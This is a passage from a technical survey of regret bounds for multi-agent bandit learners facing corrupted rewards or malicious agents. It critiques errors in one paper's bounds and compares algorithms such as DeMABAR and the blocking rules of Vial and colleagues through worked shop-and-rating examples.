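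Shi may have had some kind of double counting in mind. For instance, an agent might record its own rating when it makes the observation and again when the broadcast comes back. With 20 agents, each would then record 21 ratings per round instead of 20. A fake rating would have a weight of 2/21 at the agent that received it and 1/21 at each of the other 19, compared with 1/20 at every agent under correct pooling. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the total shift across the team would be the same. The agents' averages would differ slightly, but double counting would not multiply the damage by anything close to N.

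### Two bounds that cannot both hold

A team that shares raw ratings can add them up and run any algorithm designed for totals, so the best raw-sharing algorithm never loses more than the best summary-sharing one. This conflicts with the proof of the lower bound, which is presented as covering any cooperative protocol under raw-sample sharing.

Suppose there are two arms and Γ = √(NT). Shi's upper bound for summary sharing is then of order √(NT), up to logarithms, while the lower bound for raw sharing is of order N√(NT). With enough agents, the factor of N outweighs the logarithms and any constants, so the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. The loss of a raw-sharing team running the summary algorithm would then have to satisfy both bounds, which is impossible.

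The formal statement of the lower bound covers only agents who append every rating to their own records, which makes it slightly narrower than its proof. But these agents make the same choices as summary-sharing agents with the same margins, so the contradiction remains unless the statement also requires the needlessly wide margin.

The upper bound for summary sharing still holds in this two-arm case, with small corrections. The agents choose simultaneously, so all N may try an unfamiliar arm before any of them has seen a result. This adds a loss of at most order KN, which is smaller than √(KNT) if there are more than KN rounds. Not knowing how the adversary divides its budget between the two arms loosens the bound by at most a factor of two. The error must therefore be in the lower bound.

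### The adversary that overspends

Shi's proof compares two possible worlds. In one, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ and the second with probability ½, and otherwise the reward is 0. In the other, the arms are swapped. When an agent plays the better arm, the adversary changes a 1 to a 0 just often enough to lower the probability of a 1 to ½. The two arms then look the same in both worlds. The team can only guess, so it plays the wrong arm half the time on average and loses ΔNT/2.

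Hiding the gap uses an average of Δ units of the adversary's budget each time a learner plays the better arm. The team makes NT choices in total, so the expected total is at most ΔNT. The lower bound depends on how large a gap the adversary can hide within its budget.

In Appendix E, Shi sets the gap to

Δ = NΓ / (8NT)

or to 1/8 if that is smaller. Multiplying by NT gives an expected cost of up to NΓ/8. The proof needs this to be at most Γ/8, and the appendix states that it is, but only by switching to another value, N²Γ/(8NT), in the middle of the argument. That would make matters worse, since hiding a gap of this size could cost N²Γ/8.

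With 20 agents, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000, the chosen gap is 0.0125. A team that guesses plays the better arm in about 100,000 of its 200,000 choices, so the adversary needs about 1,250 units but has only 1,000. With 100 agents and the same budget, it needs about 6,250 and runs out after roughly a sixth of the rounds, after which the team sees honest ratings.

Shi justifies the larger gap by arguing that every corrupted observation enters N agents' records, so one unit of corruption does N units of damage. But the adversary also has to stop the team from learning from its other ratings. With 20 shops, customers give 20 new ratings each round, and every shop sees all of them. Copying one fake to 20 shops doesn't hide the other 19 ratings, which the adversary has to falsify separately.

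The proof works if the gap is N times smaller:

Δ = Γ / (8NT)

The expected cost is now at most Γ/8. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, the adversary needs more than Γ with probability at most 1/8. With an unlimited budget, it would make half of the team's choices wrong, averaged over the two worlds. Running out of budget can affect the result in at most an eighth of cases, so at least three-eighths of the choices are still wrong on average. The team therefore loses at least

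3/8 × NT × Γ/(8NT) = 3Γ/64

This holds as long as Γ is no larger than NT. In the example, the guaranteed loss is about 47 units. The argument does not depend on what the agents send one another, so it applies equally to raw ratings, totals and recommendations.

The corrected lower bound is of order Γ, which the earlier two-product example already gave with a better constant. The corrected bound still confirms another of Shi's claims, that without verified observations no team can keep its loss small relative to NT if the budget grows in proportion to NT.

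Earlier work on teams is consistent with the correction. Liu and colleagues proved in 2021 that a loss of order Γ is unavoidable for any number of agents if the agents' algorithm is nearly optimal on honest data. The best guarantee they could give for their own algorithm was of order NΓ, and they listed the gap between the two as an open question. In the proceedings of a June 2025 conference on learning and control, Ghaffari and colleagues proved an upper bound with a corruption term of only order Γ for agents who can all play every arm.

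The agents in the paper by Ghaffari and colleagues broadcast totals, but a team with the raw ratings could run the same algorithm. The conflict with Shi's lower bound also doesn't seem to come from a difference between strong and weak adversaries. An adversary that has to commit in advance can prepare the same changes for the better arm at every agent, and those changes still add up to at most ΔNT. Shi cites the paper by Ghaffari and colleagues but does not compare the two bounds.

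### Agents that learn alone

The upper bound for recommendation-only sharing has a different problem. In the rule that Shi analyses, each agent computes its indices from its own observations, and the recommendations it receives do not affect them. The bound therefore describes N isolated learners, yet it gives them the centralized rate.

The mistake is in Appendix D, where Shi adds up the error margins. An isolated agent's margin depends on how often that agent has tried the arm. The proof uses the whole team's count instead. Shi calls this replacement pessimistic, but it makes the margins look smaller than they are. For example, if one learner tries an arm 100 times, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 is about 18.6. If two learners try it 50 times each without sharing results, each sum is about 12.75, for a total of 25.5.

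With separate counts, the loss on honest data is of order N√(KT), which is √N times the centralized rate. For 20 agents, 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 8,900 instead of 2,000. A more careful proof could not remove the difference, because any single learner loses at least order √(KT) on its worst-case problem, and N copies of it facing the same problem lose N times as much. In a later theorem on verified observations, Shi adds an unspecified loss from coordination for agents that share only recommendations, which fits this result better than the earlier bound does.

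The corruption term grows as well. Shi's margin allows for all the corruption on an arm, wherever in the team it occurs, so an isolated agent with 100 ratings of a product must assume that all of it may have fallen on those 100. All N agents must assume this, although the full amount can fall on only one of them, and their extra margins add up to order NΓ. An agent that knew its own share of the corruption could use a smaller margin, but Shi gives it no way to learn that share.

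The table compares the original bounds with the corrected ones, without constants or logarithms. As before, the example has 20 agents, 20 arms, 10,000 rounds, a budget of 1,000 and L equal to 1. All the bounds assume that the agents know how much corruption each arm receives.

| What agents share | Bound in Shi's paper | Corrected bound | Example: original | Example: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
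| Raw ratings | √(KNT) + NΓ | √(KNT) + Γ | 22,000 | 3,000 |
| Counts and sums | √(KNT) + Γ | √(KNT) + Γ | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Recommendations that agents do not use | √(KNT) + Γ | N√(KT) + NΓ | 3,000 | about 29,000 |

The last row means that Shi's proof gives no reason to prefer recommendations to raw ratings. It doesn't settle whether recommendations are better in general, because agents could use the advice they receive, or run algorithms that adapt to corruption without knowing its size in advance.

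### Where corruption does multiply

It is sensible to track how often agents use a corrupted observation. The number needs to be compared, however, with how much other data they use alongside it. If an average gives an observation the weight w, changing that observation by one unit moves the average by w divided by the total weight. Compared with an average that counts everything once, the shift is larger by a factor of

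(weight of the observation) / (average weight of all observations)

The factor is 1 when every observation has a weight of N. In the earlier example where one shop's ratings counted five times, the average weight was 1.4, so the factor was about 3.6.

Corruption can also multiply when many agents rely on data that only a few collect. Suppose 20 shops sell two products, one always rated 1 and the other always rated 0. One shop tests both, and the other 19 follow its results and ignore their own ratings. The adversary changes every 1 at the testing shop to a 0 for the first Γ customers. During that time no shop can tell which product is better, so each loses half a point per customer on average. Together, N shops lose NΓ/2 points, which is 10,000 for 20 shops if Γ is 1,000.

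If all 20 shops contributed ratings, the same budget would last a twentieth as long, and the team would lose only 500. Shi's N-fold penalty therefore holds for a team with a single tester, whether the tester sends raw ratings or totals. The choice between raw ratings and totals also makes no difference in the other exception, the earlier attack on pooled learners that use plain UCB.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm shows how a team can come to rely on a few testers when it tries to communicate less. It divides the K arms among the N agents, and each agent mostly tests its own K/N arms and whichever arm currently looks best. A leader combines the results to guide the whole team. The messages are shorter, and the team still learns quickly because it tests each arm about as often as it would if every agent tested every arm.

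The adversary in this model must prepare its fakes before the agents choose, but it can know which agent is responsible for which arm, so it can place all the fakes for a product at the one shop that tests it. That shop tests the product about N times as often as it would if all the shops shared the work, so a prepared fake is about N times as likely to hit a real trial. This appears to explain the factor of N in their upper bound, although they do not prove that an adversary can cause that much damage.

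Ghaffari and colleagues also consider agents with access to different arms. Their corruption term then grows from order Γ to order (N/N_min)Γ, where N_min is the number of agents who can play the least widely available arm. For example, if only two of 20 shops stock the least widely available product, the term is ten times as large. This too is an upper limit, so the true loss may be smaller.

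## Regret bounds for learners that share rewards or summaries

The first algorithm for teams with corrupted rewards guaranteed a loss of at most order NΓ, while the lower bound was of order Γ. Later algorithms, in which agents share only totals for each arm, closed that gap. A team that shares every raw rating can compute the same totals, so it can have the same guarantees. Unless stated otherwise, the bounds here assume a weak adversary, who decides how to change the rewards before the agents choose arms.

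### How the factor of N disappeared

The 2021 algorithm of Liu and colleagues loses at most order NΓ, plus a learning loss of order K log²T/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest gap between the best product and any other. They define regret as the total loss of all agents, so NΓ is a bound for the team. Some later papers treat it as a bound for a single agent. Hu and Chen compare it with their own bound of Γ/N per agent, and Hu and colleagues include it in a table of individual regret. With 20 shops, treating NΓ as a per-agent bound makes the improvement look 400-fold, from 20Γ to Γ/20, but the bound for the whole team improves 20-fold, from 20Γ to Γ.

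The factor of N arises because one shop does nearly all the testing of a given product. Suppose each of 20 shops serves 1,000 customers in an epoch, and the adversary uses 100 units to lower one product's ratings. If only one shop tests the product, its average falls by about 100/1,000 = 0.1. (The shop recommends the product to a random fraction of its customers, so it encounters the same fraction of the fakes.) If all 20 shops test the product and pool the results, the 100 units are spread over 20,000 customers and the average falls by only 0.005. In either case, all the shops then act on the resulting average. Over their next 20,000 choices, an error of 0.1 can add 2,000 to the team's regret, compared with 100 for an error of 0.005.

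Ghaffari and colleagues therefore divide the testing of each product among all the shops that stock it. They point out that the 2021 algorithm sets the probability of playing an arm without accounting for how many agents can play it. Hu and Chen use an even simpler method. They split each epoch of their single-learner algorithm into N equal parts, have each shop run one part with the same probabilities, and add up the totals at the end. The team then has the same kind of data as one learner who served all the customers, and its loss is of the same order, Γ plus the loss due to learning.

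This solution requires more communication. Liu and colleagues considered dividing the epochs among the agents but noted that every agent would then have to report on every arm. That takes about NK log T numbers, compared with about K log T for their own algorithm. With 20 shops, 1,000 products and ten epochs, the shops would send 200,000 numbers instead of roughly 10,000. They left open how to remove the factor of N from the loss while keeping communication efficient. Ghaffari and colleagues say they have solved this problem, but they count the number of broadcasts, not their length. It still seems to be an open question whether a team can achieve a loss of order Γ with only K log T numbers.

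When shops stock different products, the corruption term of Ghaffari and colleagues is (N/N_min)Γ. Achieving even this depends on how the shops combine their totals. Suppose one of 20 shops recommends a product to half of its 1,000 customers, and each of the others recommends it to 1 per cent of theirs. The product then has 500 trials at the first shop and ten at each of the others, or 690 in all. The adversary changes ones to zeros for 100 of the first shop's customers, about 50 of whom are recommended the product. If the shops divide the sum of all the ratings by 690, the average falls by about 0.07.

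Ghaffari and colleagues instead compute an average for each shop and give the shops equal weight. The first shop's average falls by 0.1, so the combined average falls by only 0.005. With simple division, the corruption term in their bound rises to NΓ. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that simple division loses that much.

Equal weights work less well against a strong adversary, who sees which customers receive the product. One fake rating among the ten at a small tester moves the equally weighted average by 0.005, but the simple average by only about 0.001. The best way to combine the same totals therefore depends on what the adversary knows.

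### One epoch of DeMABAR

Hu and colleagues extend these methods to networks in which a shop hears only from its neighbours, or from shops a few links away if its neighbours forward messages. Their algorithm, DeMABAR ("Decentralized Multi-Agent Bandit Algorithm with Robustness"), builds on the single-learner algorithm BARBAR. Like BARBAR, it works in epochs and keeps testing products that look bad.

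At the start of an epoch, each shop has an estimated gap g for every product, computed from the previous epoch. It plans to recommend the product this many times:

planned trials = the smaller of 16λ / ((1 − 2α) v g²) and λ × 4^(m−1) / ((1 − 2α) v)

Here m is the epoch number, and v is the number of shops that pool their reports. The team chooses α, the largest fraction of corrupted shops it wants to withstand, and λ is 512 ln(2NT). A product that looks twice as far behind gets a quarter of the trials, up to the cap. The product that led in the previous epoch gets the remaining customers.

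With ten products and all shops connected, a product that seems to be 0.5 behind the leader gets about 0.6 per cent of the customers in the sixth epoch. One that seems to be 0.2 behind gets 3.9 per cent, and none except the leader gets more than 10 per cent. The shop picks a product at random for each customer, with these percentages as probabilities. In the seventh epoch, the 0.6 and 3.9 per cent fall to a quarter of their values, but the epoch is four times as long, so the number of trials stays the same. The bound contains log²T because there are about log T epochs and λ, which sets the number of trials in each, also grows with log T.

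A fixed formula sets the length of every epoch, so all the shops finish each epoch together. (The length doubles each time in the printed algorithm, but in the proofs it quadruples.) The constants are very large. With ten shops, ten products, 100,000 customers per shop and α = 0.2, the first epoch lasts about 12,400 customers per shop, and every product gets equal treatment throughout it. Anyone using the method in practice would probably want a much smaller λ.

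After the epoch, each shop sends its name, the sum of the ratings for each product, and the planned number of trials. If messages must travel several links, the shops keep recommending their current favourites while they wait and don't record those ratings. Each recipient then filters the reports for every product in two steps.

First it drops the neighbours whose planned number of trials is too low for the accuracy it needs. If this would leave less than a fraction 1 − 2α of the shops, it keeps them all and accepts a lower accuracy. It then divides each remaining sum by the planned number of trials, sorts the resulting averages, and removes equal numbers from the top and bottom so that about a fraction 1 − 2α of the shops remains. With ten shops and α = 0.2, it drops the two highest and two lowest averages and uses the mean of the other six.

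The shop computes new gaps from these trimmed means. It subtracts an eighth of each product's old gap from that product's trimmed mean and takes the highest result as the benchmark. A product's new gap is how far its trimmed mean falls below that benchmark, or 1/2^m, whichever is larger. The gap is always finite, so every product gets some trials in the next epoch.

### Why corruption fades

As in BARBAR, each epoch's averages use only that epoch's ratings, so fake ratings from earlier epochs affect only how often the shops test each product. The constant in λ is large enough to keep the sampling error to at most an eighth of the previously estimated gap.

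Suppose 20 connected shops each serve 1,000 customers in an epoch. The adversary lowers every rating of the best product by 0.4, using 8,000 units of corruption, and then stops. In the next epoch, the shops act on an estimated gap that is wrong by 0.4. They still test the product often enough to measure it to within about 0.05, and an epoch later they measure it to within about 0.006.

| Epochs after the attack | Choices by all 20 shops | Error in the gap they use | Largest resulting loss |
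|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.4 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 320,000 | 0.05 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1,280,000 | about 0.006 | 8,000 |

The loss keeps halving, so its total cannot exceed 64,000, or eight times the number of units the adversary used. This simplified calculation ignores chance and the smallest gap that the algorithm allows. The multiple would be the same for 40 shops, because the adversary would need twice as many units to lower all the ratings by 0.4. The multiple in the published proof is much larger, about 900/(1 − 2α), so the theorem is more useful for estimating how the loss grows than how large it will be.

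### What trimming achieves

If the adversary can reach all the shops, the regret bound for DeMABAR includes Γ. If the adversary can reach at most a fraction α of any shop's neighbours, the bound does not include Γ, even against a strong adversary.

Suppose two of ten shops have corrupted ratings and α is 0.2. The honest shops' averages for a product are 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, with a mean of 0.60. If the adversary changes every rating at the two corrupted shops to zero, trimming removes both zero averages. If it moves the two corrupted averages to 0.585, trimming keeps them but removes two honest averages below them and two above them. Any corrupted average that trimming keeps lies between honest averages that trimming removes, so it can do little harm.

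With zeros at both shops, the trimmed mean is 0.592, slightly below 0.60 because trimming also removes the two highest honest averages. With ones at both shops, it is 0.608. The adversary cannot move it outside this range, however much data it corrupts at those shops. Chance differences between the honest averages determine the width of the range, and they shrink as the shops collect more ratings.

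The team has to choose α in advance, and a high value raises the regret bound, which contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α). This factor is 1.7 for α = 0.2 and 5 for α = 0.4. If the team sets α too low, corrupted averages that don't lie between honest ones can survive the trimming. Fading still protects the algorithm then, but more slowly, and the loss includes a term of order Γ/(1 − 2α).

The table gives all these bounds as team regret, for shops that can all communicate with each other. It omits constants and factors that don't grow with T, but keeps factors in N and α. Σ(1/gap) is the sum of 1/gap over all inferior products.

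| Algorithm | Corruption term | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | NΓ | K log²T/Δ |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, different products | (N/N_min)Γ | K log²T/Δ |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, same products | Γ | K log²T/Δ |
| Hu and Chen | Γ | log²T × Σ(1/gap) |
| DeMABAR, any shops corrupted | Γ/(1 − 2α) | (log²T × Σ(1/gap) + K log T/Δ) / (1 − 2α) |
| DeMABAR, at most a fraction α corrupted | none | the same |

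The learning term in Liu and colleagues' regret bound uses the smallest gap for every product, so it can be much larger than Hu and Chen's, which uses each product's own gap. If one product is 0.01 behind the best and eight are 0.5 behind, Liu and colleagues' K/Δ is 1,000, while Hu and Chen's Σ(1/gap) is 116.

On a sparse network, DeMABAR's individual corruption term is Γ divided by the size of the smallest neighbourhood. Adding this up for 20 shops that each pool with four others gives a team term of 4Γ, before the factor for α. This probably overstates the loss, because each shop's bound includes the whole budget even though a fake at one shop directly affects only its neighbours' averages.

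### When messages are false

The results so far assume that shops report their records faithfully, even if the records contain fakes. *One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. According to Hu and colleagues, its model allows an adversary to alter any reward that one agent sends to another.

If an adversary corrupts only the messages between shops, each shop's own observations remain clean, so a shop that ignored all messages would do as well as it would alone. An adversary that can alter only a few messages does more damage when shops share totals than when they share individual ratings. A recipient can check that a single rating lies between 0 and 1, so altering one changes the recipient's total by at most 1. A message that sums 500 ratings can pass a similar check with any value between 0 and 500, so altering it can change the recipient's total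 by as much as 500. Ghaffari and colleagues leave corrupted messages to future work.

In an ordinary pool, a single Byzantine shop could report a million ratings of zero and outweigh everyone else. DeMABAR prevents this by giving every report that survives the filter the same weight, however many trials it claims. Claiming a very low number doesn't help the shop either, because the recipient drops the report, and the dishonest shops are too few to trigger the rule that restores all the reports.

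When some learners may be dishonest, each learner in DeMABAR uses only information from its direct neighbours, because a dishonest learner could alter the messages it forwards. The benefit of sharing then depends on how many direct neighbours a learner has, not on the size of the network.

According to Hu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues introduced the first algorithm robust to Byzantine agents on a network without a central server in 2023. It guarantees each honest agent lower regret than it would have alone, but only by a constant factor, so more neighbours do not improve the order of the bound. For each inferior product, the bound is of order log T/gap, and the agents together send NT broadcasts. DeMABAR's bound is of order log²(NT)/((1 − 2α) v × gap), plus a smaller term, and its agents together send about N log(NT) broadcasts.

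The extra logarithm in DeMABAR's bound cancels much of its benefit for small teams. With 20 connected shops, 10,000 customers each and α = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, Zhu and colleagues' bound is 9.2/gap per shop and DeMABAR's main term is 9.3/gap. With 200 shops, DeMABAR's main term falls to 1.3/gap. Its larger advantage is in communication, since the 20 shops need roughly 240 broadcasts instead of 200,000.

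### What a dishonest fraction costs

*Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) studies Byzantine agents who communicate through a central server. In a linear bandit, each product has d known features, such as its price and size, and its average rating is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown but the same for every product, so a rating of one product also gives information about the others. A single learner has regret of order √(dT) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

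The server keeps a list of products that may still be the best. In each epoch it chooses the most informative ones to test and divides the trials equally among the shops. Each shop estimates the d weights from its own ratings and sends the estimate to the server. The server predicts each product's rating from every shop's estimate and takes the median of the N predictions.

The server then permanently removes any product whose median is too far below the highest. This is safe with high probability because most shops report honestly in every epoch and the server widens its error margin by a factor of 1 + α√N to allow for the rest. The algorithm has to know α, which must be less than one half.

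Each honest agent's regret is then at most of order

(α + 1/√N) × √(dT)

up to logarithms. The second term, 1/√N, is the usual benefit of pooling, and the first is the cost of dishonest agents. The table gives the bound as a multiple of √(dT), so an agent learning alone would have 1.

| Dishonest fraction α | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

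With 100 agents, sharing cuts the regret bound tenfold if all are honest, about sevenfold if five are dishonest, and about threefold if 20 are, so cooperating is worthwhile in all three cases. Adding agents while the dishonest fraction α stays fixed helps less and less, because the bound can never fall below α times the bound for an agent learning alone. The two terms are equal when α is 1/√N, which is 10 per cent for 100 agents and 1 per cent for 10,000.

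The server could also have collected the raw ratings, cleaned each round's ratings across the shops with a median or trimmed mean, and then estimated the weights. Mitra and colleagues found that this can add a factor of √d to the regret bound, where d is the number of product features. With 25 features, that factor is 5. Combining the shops' weight estimates directly, before making any predictions, can add the same factor. So access to raw ratings does not by itself make a team safer. In this case it is better to clean the predictions that the server needs for its decisions.

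They also prove that a loss of order α√T per honest agent is unavoidable, however large the team. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same two arms. A different arm is better in each world, by about α/√T, and the dishonest agents choose their reports so that the server sees the same mixture of data in both. This lower bound depends on α and T in the same way as the first term of the upper bound, but it lacks that term's factor of √d. Whether the factor is necessary remains open. The proof assumes that the server gives every agent the same arm in each round and that each agent is dishonest independently with probability α.

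Dishonest agents with no budget limit can do less harm than an adversary with a limited budget who reaches every agent. Suppose 100 shops each serve 10,000 customers and sell two products. If five shops are dishonest, they control 50,000 ratings, and the bound on the other 95 shops' total loss is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If an adversary instead falsifies the first 500 ratings at each of the 100 shops, also 50,000 in total, the team loses 25,000 in the earlier example, where one product is always rated 1 and the other always 0. With 100 times as many customers and the same fraction of false ratings, the bound for five dishonest shops rises about tenfold, while the loss from false ratings spread across all shops rises a hundredfold.

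### A missing term in DeMABAR's bound

The lower bound of Mitra and colleagues conflicts with DeMABAR's guarantee for very large teams. When all the shops are connected, DeMABAR's upper bound on each honest shop's loss is divided by N, so for a fixed α and T it falls towards zero as the team grows, ignoring logarithmic factors. But according to the lower bound, a loss of order α√T is unavoidable for any number of shops.

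DeMABAR's shops choose their products separately, so the published lower bound does not strictly apply to them, but its argument can be extended. The dishonest shops can follow the algorithm but use invented ratings, drawn so that the mixture of honest and invented ratings is the same in both worlds. The other shops' messages then contain no information about which product is better, whatever rule the shops use to choose. An honest shop's own T ratings are too few to reveal a gap of α/√T. The same attack works if the shops are honest and only their ratings are corrupted.

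The mistake seems to be in the appendix of the DeMABAR paper, in the proof that the trimmed mean is accurate. The proof correctly rewrites the trimmed mean as a weighted average of honest averages. It then applies a standard inequality for sums of independent observations as if the weights were fixed in advance, but they depend on the ratings. In the example with ten shops, the averages 0.62 and 0.63 got no weight because they were high, and the result was 0.592 instead of 0.60.

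If N shops each have n ratings of a product, trimming can shift the mean by roughly α/√n, while the error from chance is roughly 1/√(nN). For 20 shops and α = 0.1, the shift is 0.10/√n and the chance error is 0.22/√n, so the shift hardly matters, and the large constants in the algorithm easily cover it. For 1,000 shops, the shift is still 0.10/√n but the chance error falls to 0.03/√n, so the shift is the larger of the two. A rough correction would multiply the regret from learning by 1 + α²N, which is 1.2 for 20 shops and 11 for 1,000. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and a precise correction would need a new proof.

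With the correction, the bound still doesn't depend on Γ when at most a fraction α of the neighbours is corrupted, because the trimmed mean lies between the lowest and highest honest averages no matter how large the fake values are.

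## Regret bounds for learners that share only recommendations

When a shop shares only the name of a product it recommends, it can't pass fake ratings into another shop's averages. But the other shop can't tell whether the recommendation is based on five ratings or 5,000, and it can't add those ratings to its own. It can only use the recommendation to decide which products to test.

Sharing only recommendations can save about as much testing as pooling ratings does. Suppose 25 shops sell the same 100 products. If they pool their ratings, each shop tests every product a twenty-fifth as often as it would alone. If they share recommendations, each shop can test four products thoroughly and hear from the others which of the remaining 96 are worth trying. The saving depends on the quality of the recommendations, so dishonest ones are an obvious concern.

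*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) is an early treatment of this problem. Users repeatedly choose among products whose quality may change over time. A constant fraction of the users are honest, and the rest may do anything. The honest users fall into groups, and at any given time a product has the same average quality for every member of a group.

With Awerbuch and Kleinberg's algorithm, an honest user's average regret falls to any small constant, say 0.01 per choice, in a polylogarithmic number of steps, meaning a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. A user working alone with 1,000 products needs 1,000 steps just to try each one, whereas the square of the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 48. Awerbuch describes the convergence time of earlier methods as linear in the abstract of a talk also called *Competitive Collaborative Learning*.

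A regret of 0.01 per choice adds up to 10,000 over a million choices, while UCB's regret grows only logarithmically. But UCB's guarantee holds only if each option's average payoff stays fixed, which Awerbuch and Kleinberg do not assume. The users in their model also communicate with everybody after every choice, which is a lot of traffic for a large site.

### Testing advice and blocking bad advisers

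*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) returns to products with fixed averages and lets the shops communicate only occasionally. There are N honest shops and m malicious ones, and the malicious shops may recommend anything. The paper builds on a scheme by Chawla and colleagues that assumes all shops are honest.

In that scheme, each shop keeps a short list of products. About K/N products stay on the list permanently, and two temporary places are open to products that other shops suggest. The shop runs UCB on its list for a block of customers, called a phase. It then asks a random shop for a suggestion, and an honest shop names the product it recommended most often to its own customers during the phase. If the suggested product is not already on the list, it replaces whichever of the two temporary products the asking shop recommended less often.

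At least one shop must have the best product on its permanent list. That shop eventually identifies the product and recommends it to shops that ask, and they recommend it to others. Once the best product has reached every shop, a shop with four permanent products tests at most five inferior ones, compared with 99 if it worked alone. Its regret is of order (K/N) log T/Δ, plus a term that does not grow with T, where Δ is again the gap between the two best products.

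A single malicious shop can undo this saving by recommending a random product whenever another shop asks. Honest shops keep asking it, so every inferior product eventually ends up on every shop's list, and UCB has to test each one about log T/Δ² times before largely abandoning that product. Vial and colleagues prove that each honest shop's regret is then of order K log T/Δ, the same as if it worked alone, however many honest shops there are.

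This result describes the long run. In the experiments, phase j ends with customer j², so 10,000 customers make 100 phases. With 25 honest shops and 100 products, a shop hears about any particular product from the malicious shop only about once in 2,500 phases, and the first 2,500 phases take 6.25 million customers.

Their remedy is to block advisers whose products disappoint. If an adviser names a product after one phase and it isn't the one the shop recommends most in the next phase, j, the shop stops asking that adviser until phase j². A malicious adviser who gives bad advice in phase 10 has to wait until phase 100 and, if the bad advice continues, until phase 10,000 and then phase 100 million. Vial and colleagues compare this to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose rules suggest suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations.

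Early blocks have to be short because an honest shop's advice can also turn out badly. The shop may have only poor products on its list, or it may have a good one but recommend another by mistake. It may also recommend a good product that, by chance, does poorly with the recipient's customers. Short blocks give honest shops another chance to spread the best product.

The regret of each honest shop is then of order (m + K/N) log T/Δ, again plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Early bad advice adds little to this. Up to customer T^(1/K), even testing all K products adds only about K × log(T^(1/K))/Δ = log T/Δ, the same regret as testing one product over the whole run. After that, a malicious adviser can give bad advice only a few more times, because each block lasts until the square of the current phase number.

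The guarantee holds however malicious shops behave, even if they collude, watch every honest shop's ratings, or build up credibility with good advice before abusing it. It also doesn't require an honest majority, as a median or trimmed mean does. With 100 products, equal gaps and 25 honest shops, the part of the bound that grows with T is smaller than for a shop learning alone if there are at most 29 malicious shops.

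However, the part of the bound that doesn't grow with T can be enormous. With four permanent products and a gap of 0.1, a shop needs phases of roughly 400 customers to reliably identify its best product, and phases reach that length at about phase 200. The proof must cover the case where, just before that phase, a shop mistakenly blocks the only adviser who knows the best product. That block lasts until phase 40,000, which ends with customer 1.6 billion. The rule did much better in simulations, where 25 honest shops facing ten malicious ones had less than half the regret they had under the earlier scheme.

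### When honest shops block each other

The 2020 proof assumes that any shop can contact any other, so the shop that knows the best product can tell all the others directly. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) drops this assumption. On a general network, shops have to pass the recommendation from neighbour to neighbour, and each time one honest shop blocks another, they lose a link they could have used to pass it on.

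They construct a case in which the original blocking rule fails badly. The honest shops stand in a line, and one malicious shop neighbours them all. The best product always earns 1, some mediocre products earn about 0.9, and the rest earn nothing. The shops in the right half of the line start with only worthless products.

With six honest shops, the attack begins when the malicious shop recommends a mediocre product to shop 5. Shop 5 next asks shop 4, which still knows only worthless products and recommends one of them. Because this product is worse than the mediocre one, shop 5 blocks shop 4. Shortly before that block ends, the malicious shop recommends a slightly better but still mediocre product to shop 6, which then blocks shop 5 in the same way.

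The first block starts around phase 256 and lasts until phase 66,564, and the second lasts until about phase 4.4 billion. Shop 6 can't hear about the best product until the second block ends, after about 2 × 10¹⁹ customers. For a line of N shops, the delay is doubly exponential in N, and the last shop's expected regret grows almost in proportion to T throughout the delay.

The proof relies on shop 4 contacting the malicious shop in each of the first 255 phases. Shop 4 has three neighbours, so the chance of this is less than one in 10¹²¹. The delay grows so fast with N that it still dominates the average when the line is long enough. The theorem therefore shows that the rule can fail, but not that it often will.

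The simulations are better evidence of a practical problem. Vial and colleagues randomly linked 25 honest and 10 malicious shops. When each pair had a one-in-four chance of a link and the malicious shops chose their advice cleverly, the original rule did worse than no communication.

Under the repaired rule, a shop blocks an adviser only if the shop has recommended the new product too rarely and its own favourite has stayed the same for some time. With the settings used in the simulations, a shop in phase 100 blocks the adviser if the product has had at most 1,000 trials and the shop's favourite hasn't changed since phase 95.

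The second condition works because, once a shop has had the same favourite product for a long time, each honest neighbour has probably asked the shop for advice and heard about that product. An honest neighbour should therefore be able to recommend something almost as good, so bad advice is a sign of dishonesty.

Under the repaired rule, a shop's long-run regret depends on the number of malicious shops among its own neighbours, not on the total number. Once every honest shop favours the best product, honest neighbours recommend only that product, so they don't pass on bad advice. The table compares the bounds for a shop with four permanent products out of 100, when all gaps are equal. The last column gives the coefficient of 16 ln T/Δ in each bound, leaving out terms that don't grow with T.

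| Situation of the shop | Order of long-run regret | Multiple of 16 ln T/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | K log T/Δ | 99 |
| Shares advice, no malicious neighbours | (K/N) log T/Δ | 5 |
| Two malicious neighbours | (2 + K/N) log T/Δ | 17 |
| Ten malicious neighbours | (10 + K/N) log T/Δ | 41 |

Under the repaired rule, malicious shops elsewhere can still delay the arrival of the best product, but the delay is polynomial in the number of shops and products. In simulations, the repaired rule had lower regret than both the scheme without blocking and isolated learning at every density of links. The original rule did slightly better when every shop could contact every other.

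The simulations use different settings for the rule than the theorem does, because Vial and colleagues found the theoretical settings too conservative. With the theorem's example settings, the limit on trials stays below one until about phase 6 × 10¹³, so a shop would never block anyone in practice.

### An honest adviser with poisoned ratings

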